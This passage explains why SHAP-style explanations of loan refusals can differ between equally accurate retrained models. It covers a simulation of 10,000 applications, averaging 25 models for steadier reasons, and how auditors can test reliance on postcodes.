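The three-step proof also applies to a single applicant. If two equally good models rank her features in opposite orders, no decisive ranking can be the same for both models and faithful to each.

It is less clear whether this happens more often for single predictions than for whole datasets. Caraker and colleagues argue, in a remark rather than a main theorem, that it happens at least as often for single predictions on average, because averaging over many cases removes some of the variation between models. The argument assumes that the difference in importance between two features is the same for one person as for the whole dataset, which need not be true. Someone with several missed payments and almost no debt could get the same main reason from every model, even if missed payments and debt are close in the overall ranking.

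A simulation shows that the effect on individuals can be large. Caraker and colleagues invented 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonuses, and three unrelated features. They then trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal differed between models. The researchers deliberately included several similar features, so this percentage can't be applied to real lenders.

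It also doesn't show that any of the explanations was wrong. If one model relies on salary and another on bonuses, their letters should give different reasons. A lender that keeps the same model and explanation settings will keep giving the same reasons. Retraining the model may change them, and an applicant who has spent a year improving her salary may then find that the new model puts more weight on bonuses.

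The lender could get steadier reasons that still describe the actual decision by basing its decisions on the average score of 25 models. If all the models use the same reference, the average of their signed SHAP values is exactly the Shapley values of the combined model, because the values add across models as they do across trees in TreeSHAP. Retraining all 25 models would usually change the reasons less than retraining a single model, but the lender would have to run 25 models for every application.

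### What the theorems leave possible

Neither theorem contradicts what SHAP and Integrated Gradients are defined to do. In the example with t, both models' outputs rise by 1 between the reference and the input, and the attribution of 1 correctly describes that rise. The mistake is using the attribution to predict the effect of a further change. That prediction is sound for a linear model, because the slope is the same everywhere. But knowing only that the output never changes very steeply doesn't make the prediction sound, since the theorem still holds for such models.

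Counterfactuals and sufficient reasons aren't attributions, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to them. But a counterfactual can become out of date when a lender retrains its model, so an applicant who follows the advice may be refused again.

An auditor can test whether a lender's current model relies on postcodes by changing the postcodes in real applications and comparing the scores. Caraker and colleagues warn that if postcodes are correlated with an equally useful feature, such as income, an audit based on one model's SHAP ranking can depend on the random seed. An auditor who wants to judge the lender's training method or predict what its next model will do therefore needs to test several retrained models. For a complaint about a past decision, the auditor needs to test only the model that made it.
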